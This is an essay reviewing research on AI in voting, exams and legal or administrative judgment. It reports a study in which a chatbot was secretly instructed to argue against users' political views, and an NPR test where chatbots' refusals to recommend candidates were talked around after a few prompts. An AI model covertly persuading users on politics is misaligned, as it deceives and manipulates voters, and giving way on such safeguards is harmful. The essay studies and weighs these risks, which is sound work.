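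McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that National Public Radio (NPR) asked chatbots for recommendations as well as facts. NPR's testers posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives the results. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, including the excuse that the user was in a hurry, four gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates to consider. Google's Gemini kept declining, and no chatbot gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that the test set out to elicit a particular response. That is fair, since NPR tried only three invented voters in one state, but the test does show that a refusal to recommend candidates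 is easy to get around.

It is less clear that chatbots ought to refuse. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and asked it to choose a party for each. They scored the match between a voter and party *j* as

$$\text{Congruence}_j = -\sum_{i} w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is the party's position according to experts, and *w* is how much the voter cares about the issue. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration (importance 5), 4 on climate (importance 2) and 6 on taxes (importance 3). A party at 8, 8 and 6 scores −13. A party at 5, 4 and 6 scores −20. The second party matches her on climate and taxes but scores lower because it is far from her on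 immigration, the issue she cares about most.

For a slim majority of the Germans, Gemini picked a party that matched their views better than the one they had voted for. It picked a worse match for just over 10%. People with little formal education or interest in politics gained most, and they are also the least likely to use websites that match voters with parties. But Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. A voter who followed the advice would have no way to notice this. As with jurors who share one adviser, a bias that has little effect on one person's decision can have a large effect overall when millions rely on the same program.

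The score also ignores good reasons for picking a worse match, such as thinking the closest party incompetent.

### How far chatbots move votes

People may also worry that a chatbot will argue for its maker's chosen candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for either Harris or Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. Those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were three percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. When the experiment was repeated in Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects were two to four times as large.

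*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one point, and that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate support in the United States remained a month later. It also describes a larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the most persuasive setup moved opinions by 16 points on average but also made the chatbot less accurate.

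All of these people had agreed to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

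| Experiment | What participants experienced | Shift in stated vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | One conversation with a chatbot for Harris or for Trump | 2–3 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | The same, for Carney or Poilievre | 8–10 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | The same, for Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 6–9 |
| Velez and colleagues, secret persuasion | Eight weeks of occasional remarks | 1, too small to tell from zero |
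| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | One conversation about the policy | 21 |

The last two rows compare persuasion with no persuasion in an imaginary referendum on a policy that few Americans have firm views about, whereas Lin and colleagues compared chatbots arguing for opposite sides in real elections. The 21 points therefore don't mean that a chatbot could swing a presidential race by that much. The comparison within the second experiment is more informative. On a finer measure of opinion, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of secret persuasion. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did see it changed their opinions only slightly, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

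This is fairly reassuring about covert manipulation, at least by instructions as restrained as these. It is less reassuring about voters who ask a chatbot for its opinion, since they begin the persuasive conversation themselves. Such voters seem to be few so far. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 25 of them, or 0.01%.

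A ban on advice in the booth would do almost nothing about this persuasion, because it happens weeks earlier. The case for the secret ballot doesn't require such a ban either, since a voter can still reject an argument without the persuader knowing, which a tenant voting in front of his landlord could not do. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for Poilievre raised his support by seven points when it could cite facts and by only two and a half when it was instructed to avoid them. Campaigns are supposed to persuade people with facts. The danger is false claims and hidden instructions, and Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, which could detect when a chatbot starts to give more political answers to the same questions.

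### Software that votes for people

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a "digital twin", a program that learns her views and votes on bills for her. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants had chosen among policies from the candidates' programs, and the models predicted their choices better than the assumption that each person supports everything her preferred candidate proposes.

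That result points to the best argument for digital twins. Elections make voters accept a whole package of policies, including some they dislike, and few people have time to study hundreds of bills. A twin could represent someone who agrees with the left on pensions and the right on policing. It could also represent people who would otherwise not vote, and in their case the fair comparison is between a twin's vote and no vote. British law already lets voters who can't reach the polling station appoint a proxy to vote for them.

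Supporters can also argue that errors by individual AI representatives may not matter much. *Generative AI voting* simulated such representatives using data from three US presidential elections and a vote on city projects. It found that fair methods of counting votes can give sound collective results even when the representatives are biased and inconsistent.

Errors matter less when they cancel out. Suppose candidate A leads B by 52% to 48%, and everyone's twin votes for the wrong candidate 10% of the time. A still wins, with 51.6%. Now suppose the twins vote correctly for all of B's supporters but wrongly for 5% of A's. These twins are right more than 97% of the time, yet A gets only 49.4% and loses. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee the right winner. Gemini's error in favor of the AfD was one-sided in the same way. One software update could also change millions of votes overnight,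 which no proxy or corrupt party worker could do.

A twin would also undo the secret ballot. It has to store its owner's preferences, and probably how it voted, and she has to be able to inspect both to correct it. A violent husband could then inspect them too, as could a briber who pays her to change the settings and show him the screen. Engineers might hide the votes from the owner, but then she couldn't tell whether the twin had followed her wishes.

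Even perfect prediction wouldn't settle the matter, because a prediction is based on what a voter has thought so far, and part of the point of an election is that she can think again. If her twin votes as she would have voted, she gets the result she wanted without having decided anything. Defenders can reply that people who vote by habit don't decide much either, but a habitual voter can break the habit in the booth without anyone's permission.

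*Synthetic political actors* surveys projects that put forward AI candidates or AI-led parties. These threaten the secret ballot less than they might seem to, because people still choose whether to vote for them. Twins could be useful in a similarly limited role, such as showing legislators how opinion divides on a bill before they vote. For binding elections, a safer use of the same technology is a program that drafts a list of choices for its owner to take into the booth on paper. She can follow the list or ignore it, and the program receives no record of her vote.

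## Examinations and the case for unaided skill

An examination tests what a person can do unaided, whereas a voter can take a chatbot's list of candidates into the booth because nobody is testing whether she could have drawn it up herself. Employers, universities and patients usually take a grade to mean that its holder can do the work alone. If a chatbot supplied half the answers, they can no longer infer that from the grade, even if every answer is right.

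A second argument for unaided work is that it builds and maintains skill. People who always work with a machine may never learn to do the job, or may forget how. They then can't decide without the machine or notice when it goes wrong.

### Two candidates, one chatbot

Suppose Ana can answer 80 out of 100 exam questions, Ben can answer 50, and a chatbot can answer 95. If Ana and Ben both copy the chatbot's answers, both score 95, and the examiner can't tell which of them knows more.

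More careful candidates would correct the chatbot where they knew better. Let *s* be the share of questions a candidate can answer alone and *q* the share the chatbot gets right. If she corrects its mistakes as often as she would have answered correctly herself, and never spoils a right answer, her score is

$$\text{score} = q + (1-q)\,s$$

The gap between two candidates therefore shrinks to (1 − *q*) times what it was.

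| Chatbot's accuracy | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 80% | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| 95% | 99 | 97.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, only five questions separate Ana and Ben, and Ben would match or beat Ana about one time in four. Without the chatbot, he would almost never do so.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Among those who asked for help, predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they later did alone.

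*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined a math placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. Only some sittings are supervised. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% in unsupervised sittings and fell by 25% in supervised ones. For a student who started with a 60% chance of getting a word problem right, that would mean a rise to about 74% or a fall to about 53%. A college that looked only at unsupervised results would have thought its applicants were improving.

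The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the decline in supervised results could be as small as 2%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the test. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would push the two sets of results in opposite directions.

### Back to the exam hall

British schools follow rules from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) reminds schools that students must submit "their own independent work". This requirement matters most for coursework, since exam candidates have long had to give up their phones and notes. Eduqas, one of the boards, tells teachers in its *Guidance for teachers preventing AI misuse in assessments* to "Only accept work you believe is authentic." Teachers look for signs such as a sudden change in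 style. The school must report confirmed misuse to the board if the student has already signed the declaration that accompanies her work. Ofqual, which regulates the boards in England, advises them in *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) on what taking "all reasonable steps" against AI cheating might involve.

Universities tend to ban AI in assessments by default and list exceptions. By 2025 the University of Oxford's guidance on plagiarism allowed AI in an assessment only if the university had authorized it beforehand or agreed to it as an adjustment for a disability.

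Some institutions have decided that the wording of their rules is not enough to prevent AI use in exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in Britain, began letting candidates sit its exams at home during the pandemic. According to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*, ACCA concluded that AI had made online tests too difficult to police. Since March 2026, most candidates have had to go to an exam center. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, lists medical needs and the lack of a center among the exceptions. American universities have been buying more blue books, the stapled booklets used for handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales at the University of California, Berkeley, had risen by 80% in two years.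 In China, AI companies have switched off some chatbot features during the university entrance examination.

Supervised exams can require students to travel far. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports students saying that Northern Ireland had only one ACCA center and that Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. Exams also can't test everything. JCQ defends coursework because it lets students show "skills which cannot be assessed in exams", and a three-hour paper is a poor test of whether someone can plan and finish a long research project. A school that uses only supervised exams gets more trustworthy marks, but for a narrower set of abilities.

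### The calculator

Schools faced a smaller version of this problem when calculators became cheap. Many exam boards responded by splitting the test. Students in England who take the GCSE, the main exam at 16, sit three math papers, one without a calculator. The American AP Calculus exam also has parts with and without one. The SAT, a college admissions test, had a no-calculator section from 2016 until the test moved to computers, and the testing software now includes a calculator. England, by contrast, withdrew the calculator paper from its national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014.

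Researchers have mostly studied calculators in teaching, rather than the effect of splitting exams into papers with and without them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that using calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold children back. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found that students improved when both the lessons and the tests included calculators. When the tests excluded them, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm. These findings suggest that a tool is most likely to do damage while students are still learning to do what it does for them, which is a good reason to test arithmetic without a calculator and let older students use one for statistics.

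Chatbots are only partly comparable to calculators. A student with a calculator must still work out what to multiply, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole word problem. Rismanchian and colleagues describe this difference using other researchers' terms. *Cognitive offloading* means handing over one narrow step, and *cognitive surrender* means adopting the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. An exam board that wanted a "chatbot paper" to go with its unaided one would have to set different tasks, not just allow chatbots in the existing exam as many boards did with calculators.

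### Practicing with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, tested what happens to students who practice with AI and then lose access to it. The experiment covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

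The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes. Another could also use a plain chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions that contained the teachers' solutions and required it to give hints but never the full answer. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the following marks out of 100.

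| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice marks but made no measurable difference to exam marks. Both programs made students' practice marks more alike, but not their exam marks. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned any less.

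GPT-4's errors don't seem to explain the damage. It got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but students did no worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues concluded that most students were copying answers without taking in the reasoning. If so, today's far more accurate models wouldn't prevent the damage, and might make copying more tempting.

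The experiment took place in only one school. Students sat the exam straight after the practice, so the results can't show how much they would have remembered months later. The estimated loss is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about one mark to about ten.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a trial in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, those who had started with the assistant did worse and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards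 and didn't finish the work significantly faster.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. Some of this gain may have come from cheating, because the students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the test's rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the estimated gain by almost half. In a second session a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap that size could be due to chance.

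Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a modest benefit, so it would be wrong to say that AI generally harms learning. How students use it seems to matter more. In their own experiment, students who asked AI for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it write the essay lost theirs. That comparison is weak, since the students chose how to use AI and only about seven used it purely to do the writing, but it fits the difference between the two programs in Turkey.

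All of these researchers had to take the AI away to find out what people had learned, so the measurement argument would hold even if chatbots were excellent teachers.

### Whether experts lose the skill

Qualified people may also need unaided practice to stay good at their jobs. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because a pilot who relies on the autopilot may be out of practice when it fails. The same worry applies to anyone whose job is to check a machine's work.

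The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

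The study can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The clinics had also become busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.

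A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't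 decline, though the doctors may have been improving anyway over that time.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors who are used to software flagging polyps search less carefully on days without it, but recover the habit once they stop using it altogether. That would still be a problem for people who use AI most of the week and must occasionally work without it. It would also suggest that regular days without AI, a popular remedy, don't prevent the problem, because the Polish clinics already had them. Evidence that experts lose their skills is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of it among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

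### Testing people with their tools

Critics of unaided exams ask why a test should take away tools that people will have every day at work. The educator Grant Wiggins argued in 1989 for "authentic" tests built from real tasks, and some professions have moved in that direction. Since 2018 the American Board of Internal Medicine has let doctors renewing their certification consult UpToDate, an online medical reference, during the exam. An unaided exam can also pick the wrong person, since someone with a poor memory may be very good at questioning an AI and spotting its mistakes. And if Ana and Ben would both get at least 97% of their work right with a chatbot, an employer might reasonably wonder why Ana's 30-mark lead matters.

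With the chatbot, Ana makes an average of one mistake per hundred questions and Ben makes two and a half. That difference matters if the errors are serious, as they could be in a hospital or an audit, but a 100-question exam taken with the chatbot would often fail to show it. The unaided exam, where Ana scores 80 and Ben 50, shows clearly who is better at catching the chatbot's errors, provided that people catch errors in the same kinds of problems they can solve. Examiners could instead set only questions that the chatbot gets wrong, but they would have to rewrite the exam for every new model, and marks from different years would no longer be comparable.

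The case for unaided tests is strongest in school subjects that later learning builds on. It is also strong for surgeons and pilots, who may have no time to consult anything, and for auditors and others whose job is to check what software produces. Tests with tools make more sense for work that someone can inspect before it does harm, such as web design or routine bookkeeping, and for experienced people who have already shown what they can do alone. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

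Many qualifications need to test both unaided and chatbot-assisted work, and a math exam with one paper for each is a sensible model. Candidates should have to pass each paper separately. If examiners averaged the two marks, a candidate could make up for a weak unaided paper with a near-perfect assisted score that was mostly the chatbot's work.

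## The case that people are owed a human decision-maker

Some lawyers and philosophers think that certain decisions should stay with people even if a machine could make them so reliably that nobody had to check its work. They are mainly concerned with the person the decision affects, such as a defendant or a benefit claimant. In their view, that person can legitimately object to even a perfectly accurate decision on the grounds that a machine made it.

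A separate defense of human judges is that machines make strange mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) find that defense plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves".

### Role-reversibility and the jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson build their own defense on democratic equality. In outline:

1. In a democracy, whoever decides a person's case should be someone who could face the same kind of decision.
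2. A machine can't stand trial, go to prison or lose the income it lives on.
3. Therefore a machine shouldn't decide such cases, however accurate it is.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment", by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, argues that judging is different when the person doing it could one day be judged. A juror who could become a defendant judges with a sense of "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is part of citizens governing themselves. The paper suggests that courts will be ready for robot jurors when robots can also be defendants.

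Their main example is the criminal jury. They think this idea explains some core features of the institution and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason. Jurors come from the general public, decide one case and go home to live under the law they applied, whereas a professional judge spends a career judging others. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, connects the article's idea to the rule of law, which requires anyone who dispenses justice to be subject to it too. The reviewer adds that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automatic judgments of guilt.

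One difficulty is how literally to take "could". An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a sixty-year-old judge will never be tried in juvenile court. If judges must be subject to the kind of decision they are making, the argument rules out many human judges too. If they need only live under the law in general, the immigration judge qualifies, but she has much less reason to imagine herself in the migrant's place.

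### Whether equality needs a vulnerable judge

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when judges are human. But he regards it as a formal ideal about how judge and judged stand toward each other, which matters because it serves substantive ends. If AI judges could achieve those ends another way, democracy might not require role-reversibility of them.

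One purpose of requiring a human judge might be to discourage penalties that the people imposing them would never accept for themselves. A human judge may be less inclined to cruelty if she could be punished under the same law. A machine judge has no such fear, but it also has no grudges, and the legislators who set the penalties could still be tried by it. Whether that is enough protection against cruelty depends on how much discretion the machine has in sentencing.

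Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue for automation on grounds of equality. They draw on theories in which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or ranks above them. An official who may choose whether a family keeps its benefit has power over that family, even if he uses it kindly. Replacing his choice with an automated system removes that relationship, and Sparks and Jayaram think this realizes the rule of law more fully.

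But some of the official's power may only move to other people. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, Van Grunsven (2026) takes up the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt's point that engineers exercise a new kind of discretion when they design and train a system. The family no longer has to please an official but may now depend on engineers it will never meet, whose choices are often trade secrets and therefore hard for citizens, and even for judges who use the system, to contest.

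### Why mercy might resist automation

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answered that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, because people who can imagine themselves being punished are readier to spare others. Their argument then runs:

1. Mercy is central to a humane legal system.
2. Nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.
3. Therefore a humane legal system must keep some judgments for people.

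The claim about automation rests on the nature of mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a lecture in which Brennan-Marquez distinguished mercy from justice. Justice, on his account, concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and can't be fully explained by legal rules. If a rule gave every first-time offender with a sick child a shorter sentence, an offender who got one would be receiving her legal due rather than mercy. The summary's conclusion that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice is more cautious than the 2023 article's.

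Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their view to Seneca and Aristotle, who described different things. Aristotle's equity corrects a general law in a case that its makers didn't foresee. It still aims to give people what they deserve, and a good enough machine might manage that. Seneca, urging the emperor Nero to be merciful, meant the restraint of someone with the power to punish. A program can recommend a lighter sentence, but it is doubtful whether it exercises restraint in doing so.

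Legal theorists disagree about whether the law should be merciful. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, cites Jeffrie Murphy, who condemned mercy as a vice born of sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who argued that it breaches fair dealing with both victim and offender. Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff are among those who defend mercy. One worry is that people tend to be merciful to those who remind them of themselves. If two men commit the same burglary and the judge spares the one who resembles her nephew, the other has reason to feel wronged even though he deserved his punishment.

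Mercy only ever reduces a punishment, so the argument would also allow a legislature to let a machine decide guilt and set the sentence, then give a judge or governor the power to shorten it. Defenders of human judges would have to show that mercy works worse as a separate step. They may be right, since a governor reading a file has less contact with the defendant than a judge who has watched him for a week, but this is a claim about human behavior that researchers could test.

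### The reserve of humanity

Spanish lawyers have developed a parallel argument about administrative officials. Its leading advocate is Juli Ponce Solé, a professor at the University of Barcelona. He introduced the phrase "reserve of humanity" into Spain's debate about AI in 2019, after hearing his colleague Silvia Díez use it. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, compares this reserve to the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. Their secure employment helps them resist political pressure, so lawmakers consider them better suited to the task.

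His argument concerns *discretion*, the room a law leaves an official to choose between several lawful outcomes. Spanish lawyers have traditionally understood it as freedom to choose among options that are all the same to the law. Ponce Solé thinks this leaves out the right to good administration, which obliges officials to gather the necessary information, weigh every relevant factor, ignore irrelevant ones and give reasons. From there he argues:

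1. An official with discretion must properly consider the circumstances of the person concerned.
2. Doing so takes empathy and the ability to draw sensible inferences from incomplete facts.
3. Machines currently lack both.
4. Therefore no machine should make discretionary decisions by itself, unless a statute expressly allows it and justifies the exception.

Software that follows fixed rules has a further problem, because it settles every case in advance. English courts call this *fettering* discretion. A public body may adopt a general policy, but it may not "shut its ears" to an applicant who says that her case is different. Ponce Solé finds a Spanish counterpart in a 2015 Supreme Court judgment on medicine prices. The law had let officials use their judgment, but a government decree replaced that judgment with an automatic calculation based on a single measure, and the court struck down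 that part of the decree.

Software that learns patterns from data is more flexible, and Ponce Solé's arguments about empathy and inference apply to it. He defines empathy as the capacity to understand another person's situation and share her feelings, which he distinguishes from taking her side. A claimant's poverty, disability or honest mistake on a form may be relevant to the decision, and he thinks a machine that never falls ill, ages or dies can only imitate an understanding of these circumstances.

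He has in mind *abduction*, the kind of inference in which someone guesses the explanation that best fits incomplete facts. For example, a claimant may have missed three appointments. A rule may end the benefit after three absences, and past records may show that most people who miss three have found work. An official who notices that all three appointment letters went to an old address may guess that the claimant never received them, and telephone her.

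This part of the argument has dated quickly. Ponce Solé wrote in 2023 and explicitly tied his conclusions to the technology of the time. Current language models routinely generate possible explanations for incomplete facts, and one given the whole file would probably pick out the address. Empathy is harder to judge. Ponce Solé mentions a proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio to give machines sensors that monitor their own survival, which might eventually lead to feelings. But it isn't clear that good administration requires an official to feel anything, as long as she understands the claimant's situation and responds properly. By Ponce Solé's own figure, about 1% of people are psychopaths without empathy, and nobody proposes annulling the decisions of officials who turn out to be psychopaths.

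Spanish critics doubt that discretion should determine which decisions are reserved for humans. Ponce Solé quotes Eduardo Gamero, who sees no objection in principle to automating discretion. Discretion exists so that officials can adapt to circumstances, and in some fields a well-designed system may be the best way to adapt. Huergo Lora, in *Inteligencia artificial y administraciones públicas*, points out that AI can help apply legal concepts that are predictive. An agency deciding whether a firm is likely to repay a loan, for example, is making a forecast, and empathy is unlikely to improve it.

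Ponce Solé also defines discretion very broadly, to include technical, economic and even aesthetic choices. An official choosing the color of park benches has discretion, but no citizen's hardship depends on the choice. The case for a human decision-maker is much stronger when the official must respond to a particular person's misfortune. Another of Ponce Solé's arguments applies more widely because it doesn't depend on discretion. He thinks that where Spanish law gives people a right to comment before a decision, a human must consider what they say, even if the law allows only one correct outcome.

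### Dignity and seeing the person

Pope Leo XIV (2026) said in an October 30 address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, that certain decisions must never be delegated. He warned that when the authorities put someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, they risk reducing that person to a piece of data. He said decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English wording reported by Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He also encouraged governments due to meet in Geneva that November to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

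Put as an argument, his position is roughly this:

1. Decisions about someone's life or freedom must treat that person as more than data.
2. Machines are tools, with no experience of joy, pain or responsibility, so they can't do this by themselves.
3. Therefore people must keep control of such decisions.

However, "never delegated" and "under oversight" are different standards. A commander who watches a weapon choose its own targets and can press a button to stop it is overseeing the attack, but has arguably delegated each decision to kill. Leo's call for a ban on autonomous weapons suggests he wouldn't accept this arrangement, at least for lethal force.

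In their 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons distinguish two senses of dignity. *Intrinsic dignity* is the worth everyone has as a human being. Others can disrespect it, but no technology can reduce it. *Social dignity* depends on a person's role and standing, and it can rise or fall. They worry mainly about the social dignity of judges, who earn respect partly by giving reasons and could lose it by relying on opaque systems.

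This is a sensible warning for judges, but it doesn't show that litigants are entitled to a human judge. Tamez and Symons themselves accept that society may sometimes gain when a role loses dignity. Anyone who says that a machine's decision offends the intrinsic dignity of the person judged still has to explain what makes it disrespectful, since a hurried official can also treat a claimant as a number.

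Van Grunsven offers one explanation, based on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. *Moral perception*, as she uses the term, is the everyday ability to see other people as having minds and lives that matter. People often fail at it, for instance when they take an autistic person's movements to be meaningless, but they can improve. Her argument is:

1. Law at its best helps people see one another more justly.
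2. Judges learn to do this partly by meeting the people whose cases they decide.
3. AI replaces such meetings with data that a computer can process.
4. Therefore AI judging threatens one of law's important purposes.

Van Grunsven acknowledges the objection that judges often see people badly, and supplies some of the evidence for it. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. Some American legislators also supported the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 because they were concerned about biased and inconsistent judges. The resulting sentencing grid was so mechanical that federal officials wrote a computer program to apply it.

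Van Grunsven replies that removing human perception also removes a way of correcting it. Judges mature and change their minds, and each generation brings new judges, while a system trained on past rulings tends to repeat them. Programmers could update the system, but someone would have to choose the new values. Her argument is weaker for decisions made on paper, since a caseworker who never meets a claimant can hardly learn to perceive that person more accurately. The argument may support a right to a hearing more directly than a right to a human decision-maker.

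### Moral judgment and answerability

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, assumes for the sake of argument that machines will surpass people at every factual task, including predicting what courts will do. He still sees a possible role for human judges because legal practice requires moral judgment. Moral judgment, he suggests, requires a first-person perspective, the point of view of someone who experiences making a choice, and AI may be unable to have one. He offers this only as the beginnings of an argument.

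Most legal theorists would accept that judges need moral judgment at least sometimes. Davis uses Ronald Dworkin's theory to show how a machine might still help. Dworkin thought judges ask how well an interpretation fits existing law and how well they can justify it morally. A machine could assess the fit and leave the justification to a person, although Davis warns that judges can't separate the two questions neatly. The link between morality and a first-person perspective is harder to accept, because Davis allows that moral judgments may be objectively right or wrong. If they are, a machine might reach the right one without experiencing anything, much as it can solve an equation.

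A more practical argument is that people whom the state harms should have someone who can explain the decision and take the blame. On this view, a person must make the decision because a machine can't take blame. Ponce Solé cites a warning by the legal scholar McCann that officials will be tempted to hide behind the machine. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, which examines automated decisions on eligibility and sanctions, makes a similar point about tools that obscure responsibility and mishandle unusual cases. Leo XIV raised the same concern about proposals to give AI legal personhood, which he said could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

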